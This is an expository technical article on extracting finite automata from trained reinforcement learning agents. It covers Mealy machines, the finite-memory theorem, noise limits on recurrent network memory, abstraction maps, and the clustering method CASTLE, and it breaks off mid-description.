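# Extracting finite automata from black-box reinforcement learning agents: methods and guarantees

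## What it means to describe a trained agent as a finite automaton

Automaton extraction is the construction of a small finite-state machine that behaves like a trained reinforcement learning agent. The agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can read its behaviour off its numerical weights. The machine can be drawn as a few states connected by arrows, each labelled with something the agent observes and what it does in response. In the 1990s, researchers were already extracting such machines from recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Interest has recently returned.

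In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to order platelets for a blood bank. The network observes the day of the week, the pending orders and the stock at each remaining shelf life, then chooses the size of the next order. It receives a penalty for every unit that expires unused and every unit of demand that it cannot meet. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trace is the sequence of observations and actions from one episode.

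The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Gross's agent sees the whole state, but many agents see only part of it, which is called partial observability. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A robot starts at random in one of the four cells of a two-by-two grid and has to reach the bottom right, but its sensors give the same reading in both left-hand cells. This ambiguity does no harm, because "go right" is a good move from either cell. More often, an agent that cannot see the whole state has to remember something, and automata are useful in those cases.

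Black-box access means seeing only an agent's inputs and actions, not its weights or activations. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) uses a weaker form of access, in which an observer can only record states, actions and rewards in the order they occur. Bork and colleagues need a stronger form, in which they can present any observation sequence to the policy and see which action it picks next.

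### The key-and-door agent

Suppose an agent walks along corridors and at each step sees an empty stretch (e), a key (k) or a door (d). It can walk on, take the key or open the door. A table with six rows describes everything it does.

| Memory state | Observation | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | e | walk | no key |
| no key | k | take | has key |
| no key | d | walk | no key |
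| has key | e | walk | has key |
| has key | k | walk | has key |
| has key | d | open | no key |

Here is one episode, in which the agent starts without the key and meets e, d, k, e, d, e.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | e | d | k | e | d | e |
| State before | no key | no key | no key | has key | has key | no key |
| Action | walk | walk | take | walk | open | walk |
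| State after | no key | no key | has key | has key | no key | no key |

The agent walks past a door at step 2 and opens one at step 5, but its observation is the same both times, so no rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone can reproduce the episode. Including the previous observation doesn't help, because an empty stretch came before the door each time. No longer window of fixed length works for every corridor either, since the empty stretch between the key and the door can always be longer than the window. One bit of memory that records whether the agent has picked up the key is enough.

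The first table is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that reads one observation symbol at a time, emits one action and updates its state. Formally, it is a tuple

$$(Q, q_0, O, A, \delta, \lambda), \qquad \delta: Q \times O \to Q, \qquad \lambda: Q \times O \to A,$$

where $Q$, $O$ and $A$ are finite sets of states, observations and actions, $q_0$ is the starting state, $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ gives the action. In the example $\lambda(\text{no key}, d) = \text{walk}$ and $\lambda(\text{has key}, d) = \text{open}$.

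A Moore machine attaches the action to the state it has just entered, so that the output function shrinks to

$$\lambda: Q \to A.$$

An agent usually needs more states in Moore form than in Mealy form. The key-and-door agent needs four in Moore form, because "no key, just walked" and "no key, just opened" carry different actions and so must be separate states, as must "has key, just took" and "has key, just walked". *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) shows the same effect with a toy coffee machine, which has three states in Moore form and two in Mealy form. For this reason, most of the work on agents uses Mealy machines or something close to them.

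Trained agents often choose at random. A finite-state controller is a policy with finitely many memory states that may pick both its actions and its memory updates by chance:

$$\lambda: Q \times O \to \Delta(A), \qquad \delta: Q \times O \to \Delta(Q),$$

where $\Delta(X)$ stands for the set of probability distributions over $X$. A Mealy machine is the special case in which every distribution puts all its weight on one outcome. Definitions differ a little from paper to paper. Hudák and colleagues allow chance in both places, whereas Bork and colleagues keep the memory update deterministic, and can then read the controller as a Mealy machine whose output symbols are themselves distributions over actions.

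Like these machines, a recurrent network has one rule for updating its memory and another for choosing an action from that memory. But its memory is a vector of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Whether a finite machine can match the network exactly depends on whether the network's possible histories fall into finitely many classes, with all histories in a class leading to the same future behaviour. This property is called finite memory.

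### The agent alone and the agent in its environment

The six-row table models only the agent, not the corridors, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. It gives a response to every observation in every state, including in sequences that no real corridor would produce, and it does not predict what the agent will see next.

Running the agent many times in one particular corridor gives a probability distribution over traces, which models the agent together with its environment. This is easy to confuse with a model of the agent alone, because both are drawn as state diagrams and can be built from the same recordings.

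The standard automaton for a distribution over traces is the PDFA, or probabilistic deterministic finite automaton. Each of its states gives probabilities for the next symbol, and the symbol then fixes the next state. In the definition of *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026), with the letters changed slightly, it has a set of states $Q$, a set of symbols $\Sigma$, a starting state $q_0$ and

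$$\tau: Q \times \Sigma \to Q, \qquad \eta(q) + \sum_{a \in \Sigma} p(q,a) = 1 \ \text{ for every state } q,$$

where $p(q,a)$ is the probability that the next symbol is $a$ and $\eta(q)$ the probability that the trace ends at $q$. To get the probability of a whole trace, one starts at $q_0$, multiplies the symbol probabilities along the path and finishes with the probability of stopping.

Now take a simpler agent, with no memory at all. It walks at e, takes at k and tries to open at d, whatever happened before. As a Mealy machine this is a single state with three arrows that loop back to it, and the same holds for every deterministic memoryless policy: if the action depends only on the current observation, there is nothing for a second state to record. Let this agent loose in a corridor of four cells, in the order e, k, e, d. The floor is slippery, so each action moves the agent on with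 probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. The episode ends when the agent acts at the door. If each symbol is an observation together with the action that follows it, the traces come from this PDFA:

| State | Next symbol and its probability |
|---|---|
| start | e/walk 1 |
| at the first empty cell | e/walk 0.1, k/take 0.9 |
| at the key | k/take 0.1, e/walk 0.9 |
| at the second empty cell | e/walk 0.1, d/open 0.9 |
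| at the door | end 1 |

The trace without slips has probability $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.729$. The trace with one slip, at the first cell, has probability $1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.0729$.

The agent has one state, but the automaton it produced has five. All five are necessary because no two give the same probabilities for what comes next. All the memory in the diagram comes from the corridor. Someone who took the diagram to describe the agent's internal states would wrongly conclude that the agent keeps track of whether it has passed the key.

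Different agents can also produce identical recordings. Without the slips, the memoryless agent and the two-state agent of the first table produce the same trace in this corridor: walk, take, walk, open. No number of recordings from it would distinguish them. They behave differently at a door that comes before any key, where one agent walks past and the other tries the handle. Observing this requires a different corridor or the freedom to choose the history presented to the agent.

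In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned the logs of agents built on large language models into automata of 7 to 43 states. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one automaton built from the traces of four different language models had every transition needed to replay each model's traces. They take this as evidence that the shape of the automaton depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts around the model than on the model itself. That seems right, but perfect replay shows only that the four models share the same set of possible steps, which they may still take with quite different frequencies.

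If a model of the environment is available, one can also build the joint object by calculation, without recording anything. The result is a labelled Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state, with no choices left to make, and whose states carry labels such as "door" or "out of stock". In the formal line that Gross uses, it is a tuple

$$(S, s_0, Tr, AP, L), \qquad Tr: S \to \Delta(S), \qquad L: S \to 2^{AP},$$

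where $AP$ is the set of possible labels and $L$ says which of them hold in each state. Unlike the symbols of a PDFA, the labels need not fix the next state: the two empty cells of the corridor may carry the same label and still be different states of the chain.

How large the chain gets depends on the policy's memory. For a policy that may use its whole past, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) takes every possible history as a state of its own, while for a memoryless policy the environment's own states are enough. A finite-state controller lies between these extremes. As Hudák and colleagues set out, the chain then runs over pairs of an environment state $s$ and a memory state $q$, and moves with probability

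$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q)\big) = \delta(q' \mid q, o)\, \sum_{a \in A} \lambda(a \mid q, o)\; T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes in $s$ and $T$ gives the environment's own transition probabilities. For the two-state key-and-door agent in the slippery corridor there are four cells times two memory states, so eight pairs. Only five can occur before the episode ends: first empty cell without the key, key cell without it, key cell with it (after a slip), second empty cell with it, and door with it.

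Even if an agent is a finite automaton, the agent and its environment together may not be. In the comments on *realizability for finite state reactive agents*, a LessWrong post about agents as Mealy machines, the post's author concedes that an environment may store what the agent writes and show it back later, like the tape of a Turing machine. The agent's memory stays finite, but the combined system can then compute things that no finite automaton can.

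The distinction also determines which safety questions one can ask. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish checks on a single decision, which need only the policy, from checks on behavior over many steps, which also need the environment. A policy can pass the first kind of check at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate.

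### Why anyone wants such a machine

Many explanations of trained agents deal with one decision at a time. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually a screen image, that seem to matter most for the action, and people then use the highlighted parts to explain the agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed such explanations, ran tests on Atari games, and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable. It recommends using saliency maps for little more than forming hypotheses. Some single-decision methods are much more exact. With only black-box access to the agent, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes the connected region of states around a given state where the agent's action stays the same, and the smallest changes that would alter the action. But even a large collection of single-decision explanations doesn't describe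 what the agent does over an episode.

A decision tree covers the whole policy. It applies a series of tests to the current state, such as whether the speed is above 0.3, and ends in an action. Trees are the most popular stand-in for an opaque policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that build a readable substitute, of which 17 use trees and 9 use graphs of some kind, including automata. For a memoryless policy the tree is probably the better choice, because the matching Mealy machine has only one state and everything of interest is in the rule from observation to action. But Bewley and Lawry point out that a tree fitted to state-action pairs ignores the order in which they occurred, so it can't be used to answer questions about how a run unfolds. A tree whose only inputs are e, k and d must pick one action for all doors, and will be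 wrong about some of them however many episodes it is trained on. It would do perfectly well if the observation included a "has key" flag. Bewley and Lawry partly address this loss of order by adding transition probabilities between the leaves of their tree, which turns it into a probabilistic finite-state machine of the agent and environment together. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate a similar joint model from observation alone, with one set of probabilities for the agent's actions and another for the environment's response.

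An automaton shows memory as states and repetition as loops. In the key-and-door machine, take leads from "no key" to "has key" and open leads back, forming a visible loop. The machines that Cho and colleagues built from coding agents' logs show loops between searching and editing that are scattered over long runs of text in the raw logs. Bork and colleagues argue that a Mealy machine is far smaller than a table of the same policy with one row for every observation history, and is therefore easier to understand, maintain and certify. The smaller size doesn't establish that people understand agents better with an automaton, which has to be tested empirically.

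The strongest reason to describe an agent as a finite automaton may be that a computer can check a finite machine exhaustively. In the slippery corridor, the pair of door and "no key" never occurs, so the two-state agent cannot reach the door without the key. It reaches the door within four moves if at least three of them succeed, which has probability $4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 + 0.9^4 = 0.9477$. Programs called model checkers compute such probabilities exactly for chains far too large to work through by hand. For the platelet policy, Gross obtained a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of a full inventory.

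Gross built the chain from the network's own decisions in every state it could reach, so the percentages hold for the network itself, provided the model of the blood bank is right. Hudák and colleagues instead extract a controller from a recurrent network, treating the network as a black box. They can only estimate the network's performance, from 512 simulated runs, but they can compute the controller's. On a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, controllers with about four memory states reached a verified value of 0.85, level with the estimate for the network. On a drone problem, the network's estimated value was 0.61 and the controller's verified value was 0.58. The guarantee holds if the controller runs in the network's place, but if the network stays in charge, the verified value applies only to the extent that the two match.

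## Which agents can be matched by a finite automaton

A finite automaton can reproduce an agent exactly only if the agent has finite memory. For a deterministic agent that acts once per observation, finite memory is also sufficient. *realizability for finite state reactive agents* proves both directions, and the proof turns the agent's classes of histories into the states of a machine.

### The finite-memory theorem

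Let $O^*$ be the set of all finite observation histories and $A^*$ the set of all finite action sequences. A deterministic behaviour is a function $f: O^* \to A^*$. Some Mealy machine produces $f$ if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The agent emits one action per observation, so $|f(u)| = |u|$ for every history $u$.
2. It never revises a past action, so $f(u)$ is the beginning of $f(uw)$ for every continuation $w$.
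3. It has finite memory.

Let $f_u(w)$ be the list of actions that the agent takes during $w$ if it has already seen $u$, so that $f(uw) = f(u)\,f_u(w)$. Two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, written $u \sim v$, if $f_u = f_v$, meaning that the agent acts the same way after $u$ as after $v$ on every continuation. The last condition, finite memory, means that this relation has finitely many classes.

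An agent that acts in real time satisfies condition 2 because it can't change actions it has already taken. The post's example of a function that breaks this condition is one whose first action depends on whether the whole history will have even or odd length. Condition 1 is mostly a technicality, since a machine can also emit several actions per observation. Whether a finite automaton can match a trained agent therefore depends on whether the agent's memory is finite.

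For one direction of the proof, suppose a Mealy machine with state set $Q$ produces $f$. The machine emits one action per observation and cannot change earlier actions. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine responds identically to any later observations, so the histories are equivalent. Hence there are at most $|Q|$ equivalence classes.

For the other direction, write $[u]$ for the class of $u$ and $\varepsilon$ for the empty history. The classes become the states, $[\varepsilon]$ is the starting state, and

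$$\delta([u], o) = [uo], \qquad \lambda([u], o) = \text{the last action of } f(uo).$$

These definitions do not depend on which member of the class one picks. If $u \sim v$, then $f_u(ow) = f_v(ow)$ for every $w$. The first actions of the two sequences agree, so $\lambda$ gives the same result for both. The remaining actions also agree for every $w$, so $uo \sim vo$ and $\delta$ gives the same result too. Suppose the machine has produced $f(u)$ and is in state $[u]$. When it reads $o$, it adds the last action of $f(uo)$, which completes $f(uo)$ by conditions 1 and 2, and moves to $[uo]$. By induction, it produces $f$ on every history. It is the smallest machine that does so, because every machine for $f$ has at least one state per class.

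The key-and-door agent has infinitely many histories but only two classes. One class contains the histories in which the most recent key or door was a key. The other contains all the rest, including the empty history. If the next input is a door, the agent opens it after a history in the first class, such as k, e, e, but walks past it after one in the second, such as e, e. If we write $[k]$ for the first class and $[\varepsilon]$ for the second, then $\lambda([k], d)$ is the last action of $f(kd)$, which is "open", and $\delta([k], d) = [kd] = [\varepsilon]$, because an agent that has just used its key behaves like one that has just started. Working through the other pairs reproduces the six-row table.

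The construction comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about languages, which are sets of strings. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same string to both always gives two strings that are both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton can recognise the language exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and such languages are called regular. The post replaces the yes-or-no answer to whether a string is in the language with a sequence of actions. L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying the agent, searches for these classes.

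The theorem covers only deterministic behaviour. For a policy that chooses actions at random, one can treat each probability distribution over actions as a single output symbol, as Bork and colleagues do, but an exact match then requires the policy to use only finitely many distributions. A network whose action probabilities are slightly different for every history fails this requirement, even if it nearly always picks the same action as a two-state machine.

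### Behaviour that needs unlimited memory

An agent can need only finite memory even if its actions depend on its entire history. Suppose an agent reads a binary number one digit at a time and, after each digit, outputs the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3. Every digit can affect the result, but the agent needs only three states, one for each remainder. If the old remainder is $r$ and the next digit is $o$, the new remainder is $(2r + o) \bmod 3$.

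The post's counterexample is an agent that observes 0s and 1s and acts whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. Suppose one history has $m$ 1s and another has $n > m$. We can pick $k$ so that $k^2 > m$ and $2k + 1 > n - m$, then append $k^2 - m$ 1s to both. The first history now has $k^2$ 1s, so the agent acts. The second has $k^2 + (n - m)$, which lies strictly between $k^2$ and the next square, $k^2 + 2k + 1$, so the agent doesn't act. For example, if the histories have two and five 1s, $k = 2$ works, since appending two 1s brings them to 4 and 7. Histories with different numbers of 1s therefore belong to different classes, so there are infinitely many classes.

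If a machine with $N$ states reads only 1s, it must return to an earlier state within $N$ steps. From then on its actions repeat with a period of at most $N$, so they cannot keep matching the squares, whose gaps keep growing.

Agents are commonly trained on tasks that require counting. For example, a key-and-door agent might pick up every key it finds and use one to open each door. After collecting $m$ keys, it can open $m$ doors in a row but must walk past the next, so a matching automaton needs a separate state for each number of keys. If the agent can carry at most three keys, four states are enough.

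A limit on episode length also makes the memory finite. In episodes of at most 100 steps, a counter with 101 states reproduces the perfect-square agent. Any deterministic agent with finitely many possible observations can be matched by a finite automaton over such episodes, because each history can have its own state. With three observations and 100 steps, that would take about $8 \times 10^{47}$ states. So for real agents, whose episodes always end, the size of the automaton matters more than whether one exists.

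### Memory outside the agent

The theorem covers only the agent's internal memory. If observations don't depend on the agent's past actions, the agent has no other memory. But an environment that stores the agent's marks, like the Turing machine's tape in the comments on the post, can serve as external memory.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* used this idea to design a learning agent that sees each observation along with some memory bits and can change those bits through its actions. Given enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system act optimally in a partially observable environment. For the key-and-door agent, one visible bit is enough. At a key with the bit at 0, it takes the key and sets the bit to 1. At a door with the bit at 1, it opens the door and sets the bit to 0. Otherwise it walks. Counting the bit as part of the agent rather than part of the corridor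 gives the agent two states instead of one.

Agents can also come to rely on such marks without being designed to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines an artifact as an observation that carries information about the past, such as a trail of breadcrumbs, and proves that artifacts reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In experiments in five settings, agents that left a visible path came to use it as memory.

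How much external memory adds to a finite controller depends on whether the memory has a limit. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, treat a recurrent network with $B$ bits of memory as a controller with at most $2^B$ states that sends commands to a tool and receives replies. If the tool is itself a finite automaton with a set $M$ of memory states, the network can replace it with at most $\lceil \log_2 |M| \rceil$ extra bits plus a constant, by keeping track of the tool's state as well as its own. If the tool is an unlimited tape, a finite controller can simulate any Turing machine, even if it can only read, write and move one cell at a time. One fixed controller with this tape can check whether two $n$-bit strings are equal for every $n$, whereas a controller without it needs at least $2^n$ states for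 strings of length $n$.

A language-model agent that keeps notes in files has external memory more like an unbounded tape than a one-bit board. A Mealy machine can still describe the agent without its files, because the agent reads the notes as observations. But if an observer leaves the notes out of the recordings, the agent will seem to have more internal memory than it does.

### Finite precision

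A network on a digital computer stores its memory in a fixed number of bits, so one could object that it is a finite automaton already and the theorem has nothing left to decide. The premise is true. As Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) put it in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, a recurrent network with $d$ memory units of $b$ bits each is equivalent to an automaton with

$$2^{bd}$$

states. For 64 units of 32 bits, a small network by any standard, that is $2^{2048}$, or about $3 \times 10^{616}$. Nobody could write such an automaton down, let alone check it.

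Language models have similar state counts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes them as finite-state chains, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at roughly $T^K$ for a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, that is about $10^{4699}$ states. Most of these contexts are nonsense and will never occur in use. Even if only $\beta$ tokens can sensibly follow any given token, however, the count still grows like $\beta^K$.

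These are upper limits, and the smallest equivalent automaton may be far smaller, as it is for a network that behaves exactly like the key-and-door agent. But a small network doesn't always have a small equivalent automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that some languages can be described by a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but need a doubly exponentially larger automaton. Their proof uses transformers of size polynomial in $N$ that can count up to $2^{2^N}$. They built these examples to be hard, so the result doesn't show that trained agents need such large automata.

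The practical question is whether a small automaton approximates the network closely enough. Most of the $2^{bd}$ memory values differ only in their last few digits, and a network that depended on those digits would be fragile. Theorists in the 1990s studied this by adding noise to the memory.

### What noise does to a network's memory

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its memory space like the smallest automaton for that computation. Robustly means that the network always gives the right answer despite noise of at most a fixed size $\eta$. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that such noise can represent round-off errors on a digital computer. Each state of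 the automaton then corresponds to its own region of the memory space. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook account of discrete-time recurrent networks, these regions are closed, do not overlap and have nonempty interiors, so each has some width in every direction.

Casey also derived the corollary that a network with finitely many noisy memory units can carry out only finite-state computations. The original proof of the corollary was wrong, and Casey repaired it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

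A volume argument shows why the number of states must be finite. Suppose each of $d$ units takes a value between −1 and 1, to which the noise then adds any amount between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. After any nonempty history, the memory may lie anywhere in a box with sides of length $2\eta$. If the boxes of two inequivalent histories overlapped, the network could end up in the same memory after both, and would then get some continuation wrong for one of them. So the boxes must be separate, and the space has room for at most

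$$\left(\frac{2 + 2\eta}{2\eta}\right)^d = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta}\right)^d$$

of them. With $\eta = 0.05$, one unit can distinguish 21 classes and two units 441. With 64 units the limit is about $4 \times 10^{84}$. This is vastly below $2^{2048}$ but still useless as a promise of a small machine.

Maass and Sontag report in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that Maass and Orponen extended the analysis to networks that may err, if the probability of error stays below one half by a fixed margin. Such networks can still recognise only regular languages, and they can recognise every regular language if the noise has a small enough upper limit.

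Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and Maass and Sontag found that this makes a drastic difference. In their main example, the memory $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(W x_t + h + u_t g + V_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $W$, $h$ and $g$ are fixed weights, $\sigma$ squashes each value into a bounded range, and the $V_t$ are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. The network recognises a language with reliability $\varepsilon > 0$ if it accepts each string in the language with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ and every other string with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$.

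The result holds for a much wider class of systems. The memory must stay in a closed and bounded set, but the update rule and $\sigma$ can be almost any functions. The essential assumption is that there is a target region of the memory space and a constant $c_0 > 0$ such that the noise density $\phi$ satisfies $\phi(v) \geq c_0$ for every noise value $v$ that would carry the memory from any position into the target. The set of values that $\sigma$ sends into the target must also have a finite, nonzero volume $m_0$.

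Under this assumption, each step erases a little of the past. Whatever the current memory, with probability at least $c = c_0 m_0$ the next one comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on it at all. If the same $r$ inputs follow two different histories, the probabilities of acceptance can therefore differ by at most $(1-c)^r$. Once this is below $2\varepsilon$, the network can't accept after one history and reject after the other. The only languages it can recognise are those of the form

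$$L = E_1 \cup U^* E_2,$$

where $U$ is the input alphabet, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are finite sets of strings, and $U^* E_2$ contains every string that ends in a member of $E_2$. The usual name for these is definite languages. Apart from finitely many exceptions, a fixed number of final symbols settles whether a string belongs. A noisy network can recognise the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0.

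The key-and-door agent falls outside this limit because the stretch between key and door can have any length. Suppose $c = 0.01$ and the network must be right at least three times out of four, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Since $0.99^{69} < 0.5$, the network can't reliably distinguish having the key from not having it after 69 empty cells. If $c$ is one in a million, this happens after about 693,000 cells.

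The results for bounded noise seem to apply better to agents that run as software, since round-off errors are small and bounded. The Gaussian result matters for analog hardware, or where a programmer deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the memory. Even then, a short episode may end long before the noise erases the network's memory.

### Trained networks with small and large automata

Training doesn't always produce a network that computes robustly. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained very small networks, with two memory units and 17 adjustable parameters, on seven standard sets of binary strings. For each set, an exhaustive search had already found an automaton with two to five states. They rounded each trained network's memory to a grid, merged grid points from which the network would accept the same continuations, and counted the points that remained.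 They then repeated this on a finer grid. If a network behaves like a finite automaton, the count should stop changing as the grid gets finer.

| Network | States in the known automaton | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| N3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| N4, on first learning its examples | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| N4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
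| N5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| N6, on first learning its examples | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| N6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Every count is finite, as it must be at finite precision, but for some networks the count keeps rising as the resolution increases. Blair and Pollack take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that no finite automaton matches those networks. N2, N3 and N7 showed no sign of settling even after 10,000 passes through the training data. Between one pass and the next, N4's weights moved by a distance of only 0.004, but its count on the finer grid fell from 2,564 to 4.

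A machine with three or five states can fit the same training strings that the networks with hundreds of states learned. The small machine and the network may still disagree on other strings, so whether the machine is close enough depends on which histories matter. These networks are tiny and date from the 1990s, and only tests on modern agents can show how often those agents sort histories into just a few classes.

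### Loops in robust policies

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the same research fellowship as the finite-memory theorem, proves a modest version of the claim that good performance alone forces an agent to have a simple structure. The setting is an infinite sequence of growing environments, each with a finite set of goals and starting states. A policy's performance in one environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of a goal and a starting state. Its robustness is the rate at which this sum grows along the sequence.

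The post assumes that the policy is a finite automaton that reads the goal and the history as one string, and the state it ends in determines the action. The simplest policies always take the same default action. A lookup table, which is slightly richer, lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes a default action for all others. In a single environment, a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, so the post considers how performance grows instead. A table covers only finitely many pairs of goal and starting state and takes the default action for all others, so it outperforms the default policy by at most a constant.

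A policy that is more robust than every fixed default action therefore can't be a lookup table. It must output each of at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can handle infinitely many inputs only by going round a loop, so it needs a loop for each of the two actions. The post counts these as two distinct loops.

This condition requires very little structure. The two loops may even run around the same ring of states. A two-state machine that switches between two actions at every symbol, regardless of its input, satisfies the condition. The author acknowledges that this feature falls far short of what would make a policy an agent. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the number of states, so it gives no reason to expect that a robust agent has a small automaton.

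The theorem's premise is also hard to satisfy because it compares growth rates. Suppose there are $N$ pairs of goal and starting state, and some fixed action succeeds on one in a hundred of them. That action's performance, $N/100$, grows at the same rate as a perfect policy's, so no policy counts as more robust than the fixed action and the theorem doesn't apply.

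## Turning episodes into sequences of symbols

The finite-memory theorem starts from a finite set of observations, like the e, k and d of the corridor. Most trained agents see something much richer, such as a camera image, a vector of real numbers or several pages of text. To learn an automaton from such an agent, an analyst first has to choose an abstraction map, a function that turns raw observations and actions into a small set of symbols. If $X$ is the set of raw observations and $\Sigma$ a finite alphabet, the map for observations is

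$$\phi: X \to \Sigma,$$

and an episode $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots$ becomes the trace $\phi(x_1), a_1, \phi(x_2), a_2, \dots$. If there are very many possible actions, the analyst has to group those as well.

The alphabet must be small as well as finite. State merging learns an automaton by building a tree of all traces and merging nodes whose continuations look alike, so it needs many traces to pass through the same nodes. Muškardin explains that with a large alphabet, it often merges no nodes and returns the original tree. Algorithms that query the agent keep finding new counterexamples when the alphabet is large, and in practice never finish.

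Suppose the key-and-door agent's sensor also reports the brightness of each cell on a 100-level scale, and the analyst keeps this detail. There are now 300 symbols and 27 million possible histories of three observations. If these are about equally likely, only about two pairs among 10,000 episodes will begin with the same three observations. An algorithm can discover that brightness has no effect on the agent's actions only by comparing what happens after similar histories, and the episodes contain almost none.

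An analyst who wants to query the agent also needs to turn symbols back into specific inputs. For example, to learn what the agent does at a door, the analyst has to show it a particular door. Muškardin describes the same problem with network protocols, where a connection request can carry any message and analysts usually settle on one or a few. Testing the agent on just one door or a few assumes that it treats all doors alike, and the analyst can't tell from the resulting automaton if that assumption is wrong.

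### Where the symbols come from

Someone who knows the task well can write predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the raw state. An example that Cho and colleagues give from ProbGuard, a system that monitors agents for safety, is "there is a fork in the microwave and the microwave is on." Such symbols are easy to read and bear directly on the safety question. But ten predicates give up to 1,024 symbols, and the analyst must know in advance what matters. Cho and colleagues had no such predicates for general language-model agents, so they ran ProbGuard on those agents' logs with one state per type of activity. It ranked failing runs above successful ones only 64% of the time on average, where chance is 50%.

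If an agent acts by calling tools, its log already contains names that can serve as symbols. Cho and colleagues apply a list of rules in order: use the name of the called function if there is one, otherwise an action tag, otherwise the command in a code block, and otherwise the sender and type of the message. This gave alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. The rules take almost no compute to run, but each dataset needed its own, and a tool's name doesn't show what the agent did with the tool.

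A map of this kind can be far too coarse and still score well on replay fitness, which Cho and colleagues measure as the share of a trace's symbols that an automaton can follow without meeting a missing transition. On logs from SWE-agent, which repairs software, a map with 18 symbols scored 0.999, while a map with two symbols, which recorded only who sent each message, scored 1.000. An automaton with three states and two symbols has at most six transitions, so few can be missing. Predicting failure was a better test of the map. On four datasets where the sender-only map produced three symbols or fewer, the finer map improved the ranking of failed and successful runs by 5 to 20 percentage points.

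Language models can also assign the labels. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) had a model propose categories, merge those that meant the same thing and then label every step. Finding the categories takes a powerful model, but a smaller one can apply them. The approach assumes that the model labels similar steps consistently. If the labels vary, the agent will appear to behave randomly.

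When observations are vectors of numbers, the usual method is clustering, which groups nearby vectors and gives each group a symbol. Clustering needs no names or predicates, but it relies on states that are close together in the chosen coordinates having similar futures. With more than black-box access, an analyst may instead quantise the network's internal features.

### CASTLE

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a complete clustering-based method. It learns a Markov decision process that models the environment in the region where a trained agent operates. The agent's actions stay in the traces as inputs, and the environment's states become symbols.

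The experiments used four standard control tasks, with 2,500 episodes per task recorded from an agent that a third party had already trained. Each task yielded between 210,000 and 560,000 time steps. No raw state occurred twice, so without a map from states to symbols, the learned model would have had as many states as there were time steps.

CASTLE first reduces the number of dimensions, unless there are only a few. One option is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in state space that best separate states by the action the agent took there. The other is for an analyst to pick some features and train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from them. If the tree does about as well as one trained on the full state, the features are good enough. CASTLE then rescales the data and runs k-means, which places $k$ centres among the points and assigns each point to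 the nearest one.

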